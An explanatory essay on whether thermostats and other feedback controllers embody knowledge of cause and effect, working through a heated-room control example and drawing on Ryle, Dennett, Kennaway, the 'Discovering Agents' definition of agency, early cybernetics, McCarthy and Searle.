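# How feedback control systems embody knowledge of cause and effect

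## What a feedback controller is, and what it could mean for one to know something

A feedback controller is a device, or a part of a living thing, that measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value. A room thermostat does this with temperature, a car's cruise control does it with speed, and processes in a mammal's body do it with deep body temperature. All of these work because of facts about cause and effect. A thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is cold keeps the room warm only because heaters give off heat. But a simple thermostat contains no statement of that fact, and it would switch in the same way if the fact were false.

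Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether the thermostat nonetheless knows this. Some place the knowledge in the device. Others place it in the engineer who designed the device or, for an organism, in the evolution that shaped it. Still others treat talk of knowledge as a convenient way for an observer to describe a machine. To judge between these views, we need to understand how a control loop works and then settle what "know" means.

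### The control loop

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that can keep some measurable property of its surroundings at or near a set value despite other influences on that property. Kennaway also requires the device to draw on a source of energy to do this, because otherwise a nail that stops a plank from sliding would qualify.

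Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. In a heated room, the plant is the room and its heater. A sensor measures the air temperature. The controller subtracts this reading from the set point, the temperature at which the room is meant to stay, to get the error. It then uses the error to calculate an action, here a rate of heating, which the heater delivers. Anything else that affects the room's temperature, such as a cold night or a crowd of guests, is a disturbance.

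The heating and the temperature form a feedback loop, because the heating changes the temperature and the temperature, through the sensor, changes the heating. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as two changing systems connected so that each influences the other.

Feedback in this broad sense is much more common than controllers. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If the water gets deeper, it drains faster, so the depth returns to a level at which outflow matches inflow. An unheated room behaves similarly, because the warmer it is, the faster it loses heat. Neither the tub nor the room has a set point or a heater that uses energy to reach one.

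According to O'Reilly's *Feedback Systems*, a controller works by applying a correction that reduces the output when it is too high and one that raises it when it is too low. This requires knowledge of the plant, because somebody must first find out which corrections raise the output and which reduce it.

### One room, with numbers

Suppose that a room obeys the equation

dT/dt = u − 0.1(T − Tout)

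where T is the room temperature in degrees, Tout the temperature outside, and t the time in hours. The left side is the speed at which the room is warming. The heater adds u degrees per hour, and the room loses a tenth of a degree per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. With the heater off and the outside at 10, the room drifts down to 10.

An ordinary room thermostat only switches its heater on or off, whereas proportional control heats in proportion to the present error. Suppose the set point is 20 and the rule is u = 0.4(20 − T). The temperature stops changing when heating equals heat loss, so 0.4(20 − T) = 0.1(T − 10), which gives T = 18. Starting from 10 degrees, the room reaches about 15 after two hours and 17.6 after six, but it never reaches 20. If the outside temperature falls to 0, the room settles at 16.

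The rule itself causes the shortfall. At 20 degrees the error is zero, so the rule sets the heat to zero, but on a cold day a room needs continuous heat to stay at 20. The heater therefore runs only if the room stays somewhat below 20. Multiplying the error by 4 instead of 0.4 still leaves a shortfall of about a quarter of a degree, down from 2 degrees, and requires a much more powerful heater.

Integral control removes the shortfall. The controller keeps a running sum, S, of the error over time, and heats at the rate S:

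dS/dt = 0.06(20 − T), with u = S

The sum grows while the room is below 20 and shrinks while it is above 20. The sum can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20. Heating must then equal heat loss, so S settles at 1.0 degrees per hour when the outside is at 10, and at 2.0 when the outside is at 0. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but after the weather turned cold, the room spent some time below 20, and the accumulated error raised S by exactly the amount needed. Kennaway shows the same thing in an even simpler loop, where the action and the disturbance just add together and the action settles at the set point minus the disturbance.

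On its own, this controller works rather poorly. When the outside temperature drops from 10 to 0, the room falls to about 17, swings back past 21, and takes about two days to settle. Adding the earlier proportional term, so that u = 0.4(20 − T) + S, limits the dip to about a degree and a half and stops the swinging, while S still ends at 2.0. Engineers often add a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. The three terms together make a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, which FBSwiki lists among the most common feedback controllers.

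All these rules respond to the result. Feedforward control responds to the disturbance, before it has had time to change the result. A feedforward controller for this room would need an outdoor thermometer, and could use the rule u = 0.1(20 − Tout). That gives 1.0 and 2.0 without waiting for the room to cool. The table compares the temperatures at which the room settles. In the last column, an open window has raised the rate of heat loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

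| Rule | Outside 10 | Outside 0 | Outside 10, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Proportional | 18 | 16 | 16.7 |
| Integral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Feedforward | 20 | 20 | 15 |

The feedforward rule contains the number 0.1, the room's rate of heat loss, which someone measured and copied into the controller. When the window opens, that number is no longer correct, and the room ends up five degrees too cold. The integral controller contains no copy of the heat-loss rate and still holds the room at 20 degrees when the window opens.

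The integral controller's S settles at whatever heating rate the room needs, and nothing in the controller separates the causes of that need. S comes to rest at 2.0 with the window shut and the outside at 0, and also with the window open and the outside at 10. Nor is S an estimate of the heat loss. If guests warm the room by half a degree per hour, S settles half a degree per hour lower, although the room loses as much heat as before.

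### The causal facts behind the design

A designer who writes u = 0.4(20 − T) relies on several facts about the plant, one of which is that the heater warms the room. If a cooler replaced the heater, the rule would produce 0.8 degrees per hour of cooling when the room was at 18. The room would get colder, the error would grow, and the cooling would increase. The integral rule would fail in the same way.

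Both controllers still work fairly well when the heater is weaker than the designer assumed. With a heater half as strong and the outside at 10, the proportional controller settles at 16.7 instead of 18. The integral controller still reaches 20, because its sum S rises to twice its former value. But if the heater can deliver at most 1.5 degrees per hour and the outside is at 0, no rule can get the room above 15. The integral controller's sum then keeps growing for as long as the cold lasts, and no longer matches anything in the room.

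A controller can also correct too quickly. Hot water takes time to travel through pipes, so a controller that keeps adding heat before its last correction has arrived will overshoot. Kennaway's rule of thumb for his integrating controller is that, with a delay between action and effect, the loop is stable only if the multiplier on the error is below about one divided by the delay.

The sensor's position also matters because, strictly speaking, the loop controls the sensor's reading. If the sensor hangs near the radiator and reads two degrees above the rest of the room, integral control will bring the reading to 20 and leave the rest of the room at 18.

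None of these facts appears in the proportional controller as a separate item. The controller consists of a multiplier of 0.4, a subtraction done in a certain order, and some wiring. An engineer who knows the plant can look at these parts and explain why they suit it. People disagree about whether this fit between controller and plant amounts to knowledge and, if so, whose knowledge it is.

### Knowing how and knowing that

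In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argues that the second does not reduce to the first. He rejects the "intellectualist" view that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers some proposition and then acts on it. Ryle replies that people can also consider a proposition well or badly. If doing it well required a prior act of considering, that act would require another, and no intelligent action could begin. He also imagines a bad chess player who memorizes every maxim a good player can think to teach him and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

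One version of the intellectualist view is especially relevant to the thermostat. It holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of causal knowledge, namely knowing that certain actions, in certain situations, tend to have certain results. Ryle replies that a person might accept any number of such generalisations and still be unable to cook, and that a clever cook might never have considered one. If he is right, being skilled at producing an effect does not require knowing, as a fact, what causes it.

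A thermostat can keep a room warm without any theory, but Ryle's standard for knowing how requires more than that. He distinguishes drill from training. A circus seal can learn complicated tricks by drill, but what it acquires is blind habit. A trained person learns to judge his own performance and to recognise and correct his mistakes. By this standard, a controller would have to correct its way of acting as well as the temperature. The proportional controller corrects the temperature but never changes its multiplier of 0.4, however poor the results, so it looks more like the seal. A controller that revised its own multiplier after poor results would have a better claim to knowing how, though Ryle would presumably require more than the ability to adjust one number.

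Ryle also sets a demanding standard for knowing that something is so. In his view, someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list, but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way, no longer really knows the distance. Knowing a fact includes being able to use it on other problems. The feedforward controller's 0.1 does poorly by this standard. The number could in principle help work out how early to start heating before breakfast, or how much fuel a cold week will take, but the controller uses it for only one job.

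Ryle also anticipated the reply that a skilled person knows the rules "implicitly", and called it a "shuffle". He thought people who give this reply assume that know-how must be knowledge of facts underneath, while admitting that nobody can find the facts being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* describes a more harmless sense of the word, in which people have practised until they no longer need to rehearse the rule, but stay alert to errors and can cite the rule to justify what they do. Very little of this applies to a heating system.

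### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who had studied under Ryle, proposed a finer division in his 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation". Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains and defends it. A system represents something explicitly when it physically stores a meaningful item that it can interpret and use. It represents something implicitly when its explicit representations logically imply it. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. The third kind is tacit, and Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which gives correct answers without looking up any rule of arithmetic because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to the rules. Spitzer generalises that a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system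 its disposition to act as it does, without the system consulting it. A calculator that found its answers in a stored table would be using explicit representations.

Dennett's division fits the heated room fairly cleanly at first. The sensor's reading and the set point are good candidates for explicit representation, since each is a distinct physical state that the controller uses. But both are about temperature, not about what heaters do, and so is what they imply, for instance that the room is two degrees too cold. So the proportional controller represents the fact that heaters heat neither explicitly nor implicitly in Dennett's sense. If it represents this fact at all, it does so tacitly, through the multiplier and the wiring.

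Researchers disagree about how much "explicit" requires. In a definition by the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, which Steiner (2005) discusses in *Mental Explicitness*, a content is explicit whenever the system has an internal state whose function is to indicate it. Steiner thinks this is too loose, because it doesn't say whether one state may store several contents at once. He also distinguishes representations *in* a system from representations *for* it, which are contents that the system explicitly knows. He points out that even the defenders of explicit mental symbols accept that some rules must be hardwired, because a system that had to look up every rule before following it would never act. Ryle gave much the same reason.

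The word "implicit" is also confusing, because many authors use it for what Dennett calls tacit. The plainer terms "explicit" and "built-in" avoid this confusion. Explicit knowledge sits in a distinct part of a system that the system or its users can read, change and use for more than one purpose. This is a high standard, and none of the controllers above clearly meets it. Knowledge is built-in when the way a system acts fits the causal facts, but no part of the system represents those facts. Every controller that works by design seems to meet this low standard.

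Built-in knowledge may not count as knowledge, or even as representation. Spitzer argues that tacit structures do represent, using two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske: a representation must carry information about a thing, and it must have the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits, she says, carry information about how to do arithmetic and have that function by design. She is using "information" in an everyday sense that she admits is vague. In a stricter sense, which she also reports, a state carries information about something only if that thing reliably causes the state. The multiplier of 0.4 seems to fail this test, because it stays at 0.4 whatever anyone does to the heater. One can answer that the heater did affect the number when the engineer chose it, but then the information lies in the device's history.

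The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots navigated without any central picture of the world, considered whether they had implicit representations. Spitzer quotes him as "not happy with calling such things a representation," because the state of the world largely determined what the robots did and left them no choices to make. The same is true of the proportional controller. Some engineers go further and deny that a thermostat contains any model of what it controls. On their view, the fact that heaters heat is just a condition for the device to work, as a lock of the right shape is for a key, and few people would say that a key knows its lock. A defender of tacit representation can reply that the calculator's circuits, unlike the key, explain how someone gets arithmetic right, because somebody built the rules of arithmetic into them.

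## The room thermostat: where the causal model is kept

In a 2009 essay, "Without models", Kennaway argued that a thermostat has no knowledge of heating and needs none. He says newcomers to control theory nearly always assume that a device can hold a quantity steady only if it contains a model of what it controls, uses the model to work out which action will have the desired effect, and measures or predicts whatever might interfere. Kennaway calls this mistake the subject's *pons asinorum*, the bridge that beginners fail to cross. He accepts that engineers can put models into controllers but denies that they have to.

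The designer of a thermostat does need a model, to know that the heating should be switched on when the room is cold and off when it is hot, and to choose a strong enough heat source. The finished device does not know this; in Kennaway's words, "it merely does that". He pictures the thermostat shut in a cell with a needle, a mark and a switch. It flicks the switch one way when the needle is left of the mark and the other way when the needle is right of it, with no access to anything outside the cell.

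### What Kennaway denies

Kennaway uses "model" to mean signals inside a controller that somebody designed to relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. A controller with a model of the heated room might hold one number for the outside temperature and another for the heating, and use them to calculate a third that rises and falls as the room's temperature does. An ordinary thermostat compares a reading with a set point, and nothing in the room corresponds to that comparison.

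He therefore denies, first, that the thermostat contains a model of the room or the heater. He also denies that it senses disturbances. When the sun shines through the window, the thermostat registers only the temperature. Finally, he denies that it makes predictions. Its designer can predict that it will work, but a heating thermostat cannot hold the room at 20 degrees when the air outside is hotter than that. It keeps following the same rule, and no part of it detects the failure.

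Many readers wanted to say that the thermostat has an implicit model and makes implicit predictions. Kennaway replies that "implicit" can sensibly describe, for instance, knowledge that a person has but cannot put into words, but that applied to a thermostat it is indistinguishable from "not". If suiting a thing by design were enough to model it, a hammer would be a model of a nail. This is a fair complaint about loose talk of implicit models, but it does little to refute the idea that knowledge is built into the thermostat, since Kennaway accepts that the device fits the causal facts and objects to calling that fit a model or knowledge.

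He also describes a simulated walking robot that he programmed. The program has no information about the terrain ahead or how many particles of food there are, but people who watch the robot go around the side of a hill to reach food assume that it planned the route, and when it goes to one particle rather than another they assume that it chose. The six-legged version runs on 44 proportional controllers, each with a multiplier, or gain constant, like the heated room's 0.4. He writes that these constants "are not a model, they merely work". The robot is good evidence that simple loops can look like planning, but weaker evidence for doing without models altogether, because Kennaway says that it contains a model of its own geometry. He later added that he had picked the constants by physical intuition and a little trial and error, so even his own contribution as designer was partly know-how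 in Ryle's sense.

### Information, equivalence and stored reasoning

Some of Kennaway's readers thought he had not said anything definite. One pointed out that even a rock is a model of the universe if you interpret it generously enough. Another proposed a definition based on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. By this definition, a controller has a model of its surroundings if you could describe them in a shorter message by referring to the controller. A thermostat has such a model because you can learn roughly how warm the room is from its sensor reading. The same reader restated Kennaway's point about the sun as the claim that a controller can work without information about *all* of its surroundings.

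Kennaway answered that a thermometer contains the same information but controls nothing. Both devices may use a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and one can call the bend a trivial model of the temperature. But the thermostat succeeds because of its rule, "turn on below one temperature and off above another", and that rule is not a model of anything. This rules out the sensor reading as the place where knowledge about heaters might be, but it does not quite rule out the information definition, because the rule carries information too. Someone who found an old thermostat in a scrapyard and saw that it switched on in the cold could guess that it had once run a heater and not a cooler, which they could not guess from a thermometer. But the guess works only because designers usually connect thermostats the right way around.

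One reader raised a more mathematical objection, about controllers that behave identically. When a plant obeys linear equations, its random disturbances are bell-shaped, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best possible controller is a simple linear rule. A controller that stored probabilities about the plant and reasoned from them would produce the same outputs. The reader asked why only the second controller should count as having a model, even an implicit one.

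The same reader conceded that one linear rule can be the best for many different problems, so nobody can work out the plant from the rule without first assuming what the owner wants. For the heated room, suppose that disturbances average out to zero and that the owner wants to minimize a weighted sum of the squared error and the squared heating. By the standard formula, 0.4 is the best multiplier for the original room if the weight on the error is 0.24 times the weight on the heating, and for a room that loses heat twice as fast if the ratio is 0.32. No positive weights make it the best multiplier for a room where the "heater" cools. An observer who assumes that the owner wants 20 degrees can therefore infer from the rule that the heater heats, but not how fast the room loses heat. Without any assumption about what the owner wants, the observer can't infer either.

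Others argued from the thermostat's history. People in a familiar situation often repeat what worked last time without rethinking it, but they still owe their success to the earlier thinking. One critic said a thermostat similarly uses the stored result of its designer's reasoning, even though it cannot produce or evaluate a rule of its own. The critic added that most ways of wiring a controller would fail, yet the controllers we come across mostly work, so their fit with their surroundings needs explaining. Something must have gathered evidence about what works and shaped the controller accordingly, whether a designer or, for an organism, evolution.

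Kennaway agreed about the history but said that the finished device is "screened off" from it: if you know how a thermostat is wired and what it is attached to, learning what its designer was thinking will not improve your prediction of what it will do. The designer may even be wrong about why the invention works. Similarly, "reproductive fitness" may be why mammals can regulate their temperature, but it does not explain how they do it.

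The critic replied that, by this logic, a careful reasoner succeeds only through actions and never through reasoning. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a person who repeats an old solution can usually notice when it stops working and think again. A thermostat has no access to the reasoning behind its rule, so it cannot reconsider the rule when the facts change.

### Which disagreements are about words

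One participant concluded that the two sides disagreed only about a word, which is mostly right. Both accept that the designer has a model, that the sensor reading tracks the temperature, and that no separate part of the device contains a description of what heaters do. They differ over whether to call this arrangement "having a model", and usage is still divided. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) credits the thermostat with "a simple world model", according to which the room warms when the switch is on.

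Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Kennaway says he no longer expects to find a computer inside every mechanism that behaves in a complex and apparently goal-directed way. That is a claim about what people will find when they open the mechanism, and he says that whether the human body contains models also needs investigation. In a later exchange, he doubted that a thermostat would benefit from a model, since it already heats the room as fast as it can whenever it is on. His opponent thought a device with a model of the room and its occupants would reach the right temperature much sooner. Kennaway is right that a model cannot get more heat from a heater at full power, but the controller could use one to set when heating starts.

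The two sides also want different things explained. Kennaway wants to know how the device works, which can be explained by its wiring, while his critics want to know why that wiring suits the room, which can be explained only by its history. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when the causal facts change, and those expectations can be tested.

### The reversed-heater test

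Take the heated room with the outside at 10 degrees and the proportional rule u = 0.4(20 − T), which holds the room at 18. Now replace the heater with a cooler of the same strength, and leave the controller alone. Whatever the rule used to add in heat, the cooler now takes away, so the room obeys

dT/dt = −0.4(20 − T) − 0.1(T − 10) = 0.3T − 7

At 18 degrees this gives −1.6, so the room starts cooling at 1.6 degrees per hour and then cools faster and faster. If the cooler has no limit on its power, the room is at 16.1 degrees after an hour, 13.6 after two and 10.2 after three, when it is losing about 4 degrees per hour. An ordinary on-off thermostat would leave the cooler running.

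The rule remains u = 0.4(20 − T) throughout. The sensor reports every fall in temperature, so the controller receives evidence that something has gone wrong. But it uses the reading only to set the cooling, and no part of it compares the effect of its action with the intended effect. Anyone in the room would soon suspect the equipment and switch it off.

The test shows whether a controller revises its rule when its action has a different effect, but it does not directly show whether the controller contains a model. A controller could store the statement "one unit of output warms the room by one degree per hour" and calculate its action from it. If nothing updated the statement, this controller would also freeze the room. Some natural and artificial controllers do pass the test, and a controller could pass without storing any statement about heaters if it reversed its rule whenever the temperature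 moved further from its target.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition of agency on the same idea, and uses a heater turned cooler as a borderline case. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into action, if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is meant to separate systems that act for reasons from things that happen to suit a purpose. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

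The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3, so it should head right.

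Now suppose the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, so the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Heading right now yields the cheese with probability 0.3, and heading left with probability 0.7. This change tests the mouse in the same way that reversing the heater tests the thermostat. If the mouse learns about the change, perhaps over repeated trials, and starts heading left, it has adapted its policy to the new effect of its actions.

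Kenton and colleagues state this precisely with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Ordinary variables stand for the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which stands for how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for position is p, the one for the cheese is q, and the one for the decision is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes p or q while holding the other fixed, and sees whether the decision rule changes. If it does, the graph gets an arrow from the changed mechanism to the decision rule.

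Further experiments test why the mouse's decision rule changes. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, it would have no reason to adapt, and the arrows into its decision rule should disappear. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which would show that its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no later effect in the graph that could be removed, so the mouse's response to changes in where the cheese is likely to be identifies the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always respond in the best way to every change.

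In the heated room, one mechanism variable is the heater's effect, which can be warming or cooling, and another is the controller's rule. Changing the heater's effect doesn't change the rule, so there is no arrow from one to the other and the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool, they would probably have built it differently, for instance with the rule u = −0.4(20 − T), which would hold the room at 18 as before. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "the thermostat with its creation process is an agent". They reach a similar conclusion about most AI systems that learn from rewards, where the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't.

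### Locating the knowledge or moving the boundary

Adding the designer changes the verdict, but it would do so for almost anything. If a plumber picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Kennaway's hammer also passes if we include a toolmaker who knows about nails. We therefore learn little about a device from the fact that the enlarged system passes.

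The thermostat fails without its designer, but a designer who hears about the cooler can revise the plan before building any thermostat, so the ability to adapt is in the designer. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly attributed the reasons for a thermostat's wiring to its designers.

Kenton and colleagues also distinguish interventions made before someone selects a policy from interventions made afterwards. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler tonight, the room gets cold, whatever the designer would have done had they known about the swap. Kennaway has this case in mind when he says that the device is screened off from its design. If the heater had been a cooler all along and the designer had known it, the thermostat would have had a different rule, which is the case his critics have in mind when they say that its fit to the world needs explaining. The two claims are compatible,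 and the definition is useful here because it provides a separate experiment for testing each one.

The experiments still do not locate the knowledge in the sense that distinguishes explicit from built-in knowledge. They show what depends on what, but not whether the designer worked from an equation, a habit of the trade or trial and error.

Readers have also questioned what the definition's terms refer to. In the comments on a blog post about the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*, one reader found it odd to call a system plus its creation process an agent, since most people think of agents as physical objects. Another asked what counts as a policy in a real system, and whether a spinal reflex does. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex is similar in this way to the thermostat, which "inherits its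 agency from the humans that designed it". The author suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems, such as people, that can adapt without being redesigned or re-evolved.

The integral controller shows that the worry about policies is real. When the heater is half as strong, the controller's running sum S doubles. This counts as adapting to a change in what its action does if the policy is the current heating rate S, but not if the policy is the whole rule for turning past errors into heat, because that rule stays the same. With the reversed heater, S moves in the wrong direction and makes the room colder. That case is easier because the controller fails to adapt usefully under either definition of the policy.

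Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it senses. They argue that an observer has to make a separate, arbitrary choice before judging each condition. For example, an observer can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways, and its fixed rule counts as adaptive if only the output has to change, but not if the rule itself must. Their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, and "arbitrary" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether the box on the wall will cope with a new heater has good reason to draw the boundary around the box, and the experiment then has a definite result.

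### Degrees of agency

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no verdict, but members of the same group have since moved away from that. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how wide a range of changes. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The paper ranks a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat, which can choose only the heater's output. This view can describe both the thermostat and its designer, who adapts over weeks or months while the thermostat does not adapt at all.

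Two more recent definitions restore some of what the purely behavioural test left out. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires the system to have an "outcome model", meaning that it can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The designer meets this condition, but on Kennaway's account the thermostat does not. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent. It gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, because the device senses the effect of its own switching, but concludes that the device lacks revision.

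In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues objected that the earlier method needs someone to label the mechanism variables by hand and sorts systems only into agents and non-agents. They instead score a system by how much better one can predict its actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with some level of skill, than by guessing at random. A mouse that can tell where the cheese is scores 0.69 if it always goes towards it, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions, 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time, and 0 if it moves at random.

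If we treat each switching decision separately, an on-off thermostat that always makes the right choice also scores 0.69, even with no designer included. It gets the same score if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The measure gives its maximum score to a system that reliably does the worst possible thing, because such consistency is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. They also note that their measure covers only behaviour in the conditions tested. They suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely predict its behaviour.

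## Whether a thermostat has a goal or a belief

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would keep following the same rule even if its action had a different effect. An older definition of having a goal is much less strict. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described some machines as "intrinsically purposeful", giving the example of a torpedo that steers itself towards its target. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

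### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored what is inside a thing and looked only at how its output depends on its input. They called behaviour active when the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown ball behaves passively. They called active behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. They called purposeful behaviour teleological when the remaining error controls it along the way. This is negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain action that would otherwise overshoot.

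A thermostat together with its furnace seems to meet the definition of goal-directed behavior in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". The furnace supplies energy by burning fuel, an observer can easily treat the set temperature as the goal, and the difference between the set and actual temperatures controls the heating. On the paper's scale, the thermostat belongs with the amoeba, which follows a source without anticipating where it will go, and below the cat, which runs to where the mouse will be.

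"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that not every machine has a purpose. Designers make roulette wheels to behave randomly. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move toward any particular final position. People use guns for definite purposes, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to what a gun does, since they can also fire it at random.

The definition answers an old objection to purposes in science, that a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause what happens now. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the correction. The definition also led to a hypothesis about the brain. A machine that corrects itself too strongly can swing back and forth more and more widely until it misses its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they carry a glass of water to their mouths, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that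 the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. This phrase is the weak point, and the paper admits that it is vague. It defends the concept with the example of voluntary action. Someone who picks up a glass decides to drink, not which muscles to contract, so the paper considers the purpose a physiological fact and not an observer's choice. But this evidence about people does not show that a torpedo's purpose is also independent of the observer.

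In 1950, a single issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Taylor objected that far too much would count as purposeful. A clock driven by a falling weight would also count, since it stores its own energy and ends in a definite final condition, with the weight on the floor. Requiring feedback does not exclude every such case. A charged capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, drains through a wire at a rate proportional to the remaining charge. If an observer calls "empty" the goal, the remaining charge is the error, and it controls the capacitor's behaviour from start to finish, as in a proportional controller.

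One could answer that a torpedo, unlike a capacitor, has a part that carries a signal about its target. But finding that part requires examining the torpedo's internal structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues chose to leave out of their method. Grigore (2025) finds a similar gap in a theory that explains human action as compensation for a perceived lack, just as a thermostat makes corrections. Grigore argues that the theory needs a clearer account of what counts as compensating before it can distinguish a compensatory action from a random event or a mere causal effect.

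Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not said what he meant by purpose, and that this weakened his criticisms. Taylor agreed that he had not said, but denied that this weakened them. He seems right, because one can show that a definition is too broad without having a better one. He then defined purpose as requiring a desire for some future state of affairs and a belief, possibly tacit, that the behaviour would help bring it about. On this view, a thermostat can have a goal only if it also has a causal belief.

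The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that such machines have no needs. For Jonas, a torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who launched it. An animal has purposes of its own because it must keep feeding and acting to go on existing, while a machine exists whether or not it is running. A mammal that stops regulating its temperature may soon die, but switching a thermostat off for the summer does it no harm. This is a good reason to deny that the thermostat has anything at stake. It does not refute the 1943 classification, though, because Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose without asking whether reaching the goal benefits the machine.

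### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was willing to ascribe beliefs as well as goals to thermostats. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

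McCarthy expresses this with a function B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentences are in the observer's language, and McCarthy does not assume that the machine contains them. He therefore says that the thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold".

To keep the ascription of beliefs from becoming arbitrary, McCarthy judges a whole set of them at once. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as new observations arrive, and lead the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. The observer should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which means ascribing none to stones. McCarthy compares the task to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses a cipher and accepts it if it turns the text into a plausible message, and two different solutions almost never fit unless the text is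 very short. A thermostat does so little that, as with a very short text, more than one solution can fit. McCarthy offers a second scheme, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is not clear which scheme is better.

He also concedes that engineers can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them. He chose the example partly to provoke, and partly because its simplicity makes it clearer what such an ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs can help with repairs. When part of his own house was too hot, he could ask which thermostat mistakenly believed that something was too cold. None did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy says that a more advanced system would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded, and would adapt when they failed. The reversed-heater test checks for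 roughly this ability.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, criticized McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle was arguing that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols and producing answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Some critics replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle thought that this reply would imply that stomachs and livers understand things too, since someone can describe them as processing information, and he cited McCarthy's claim as an example of the same mistake.

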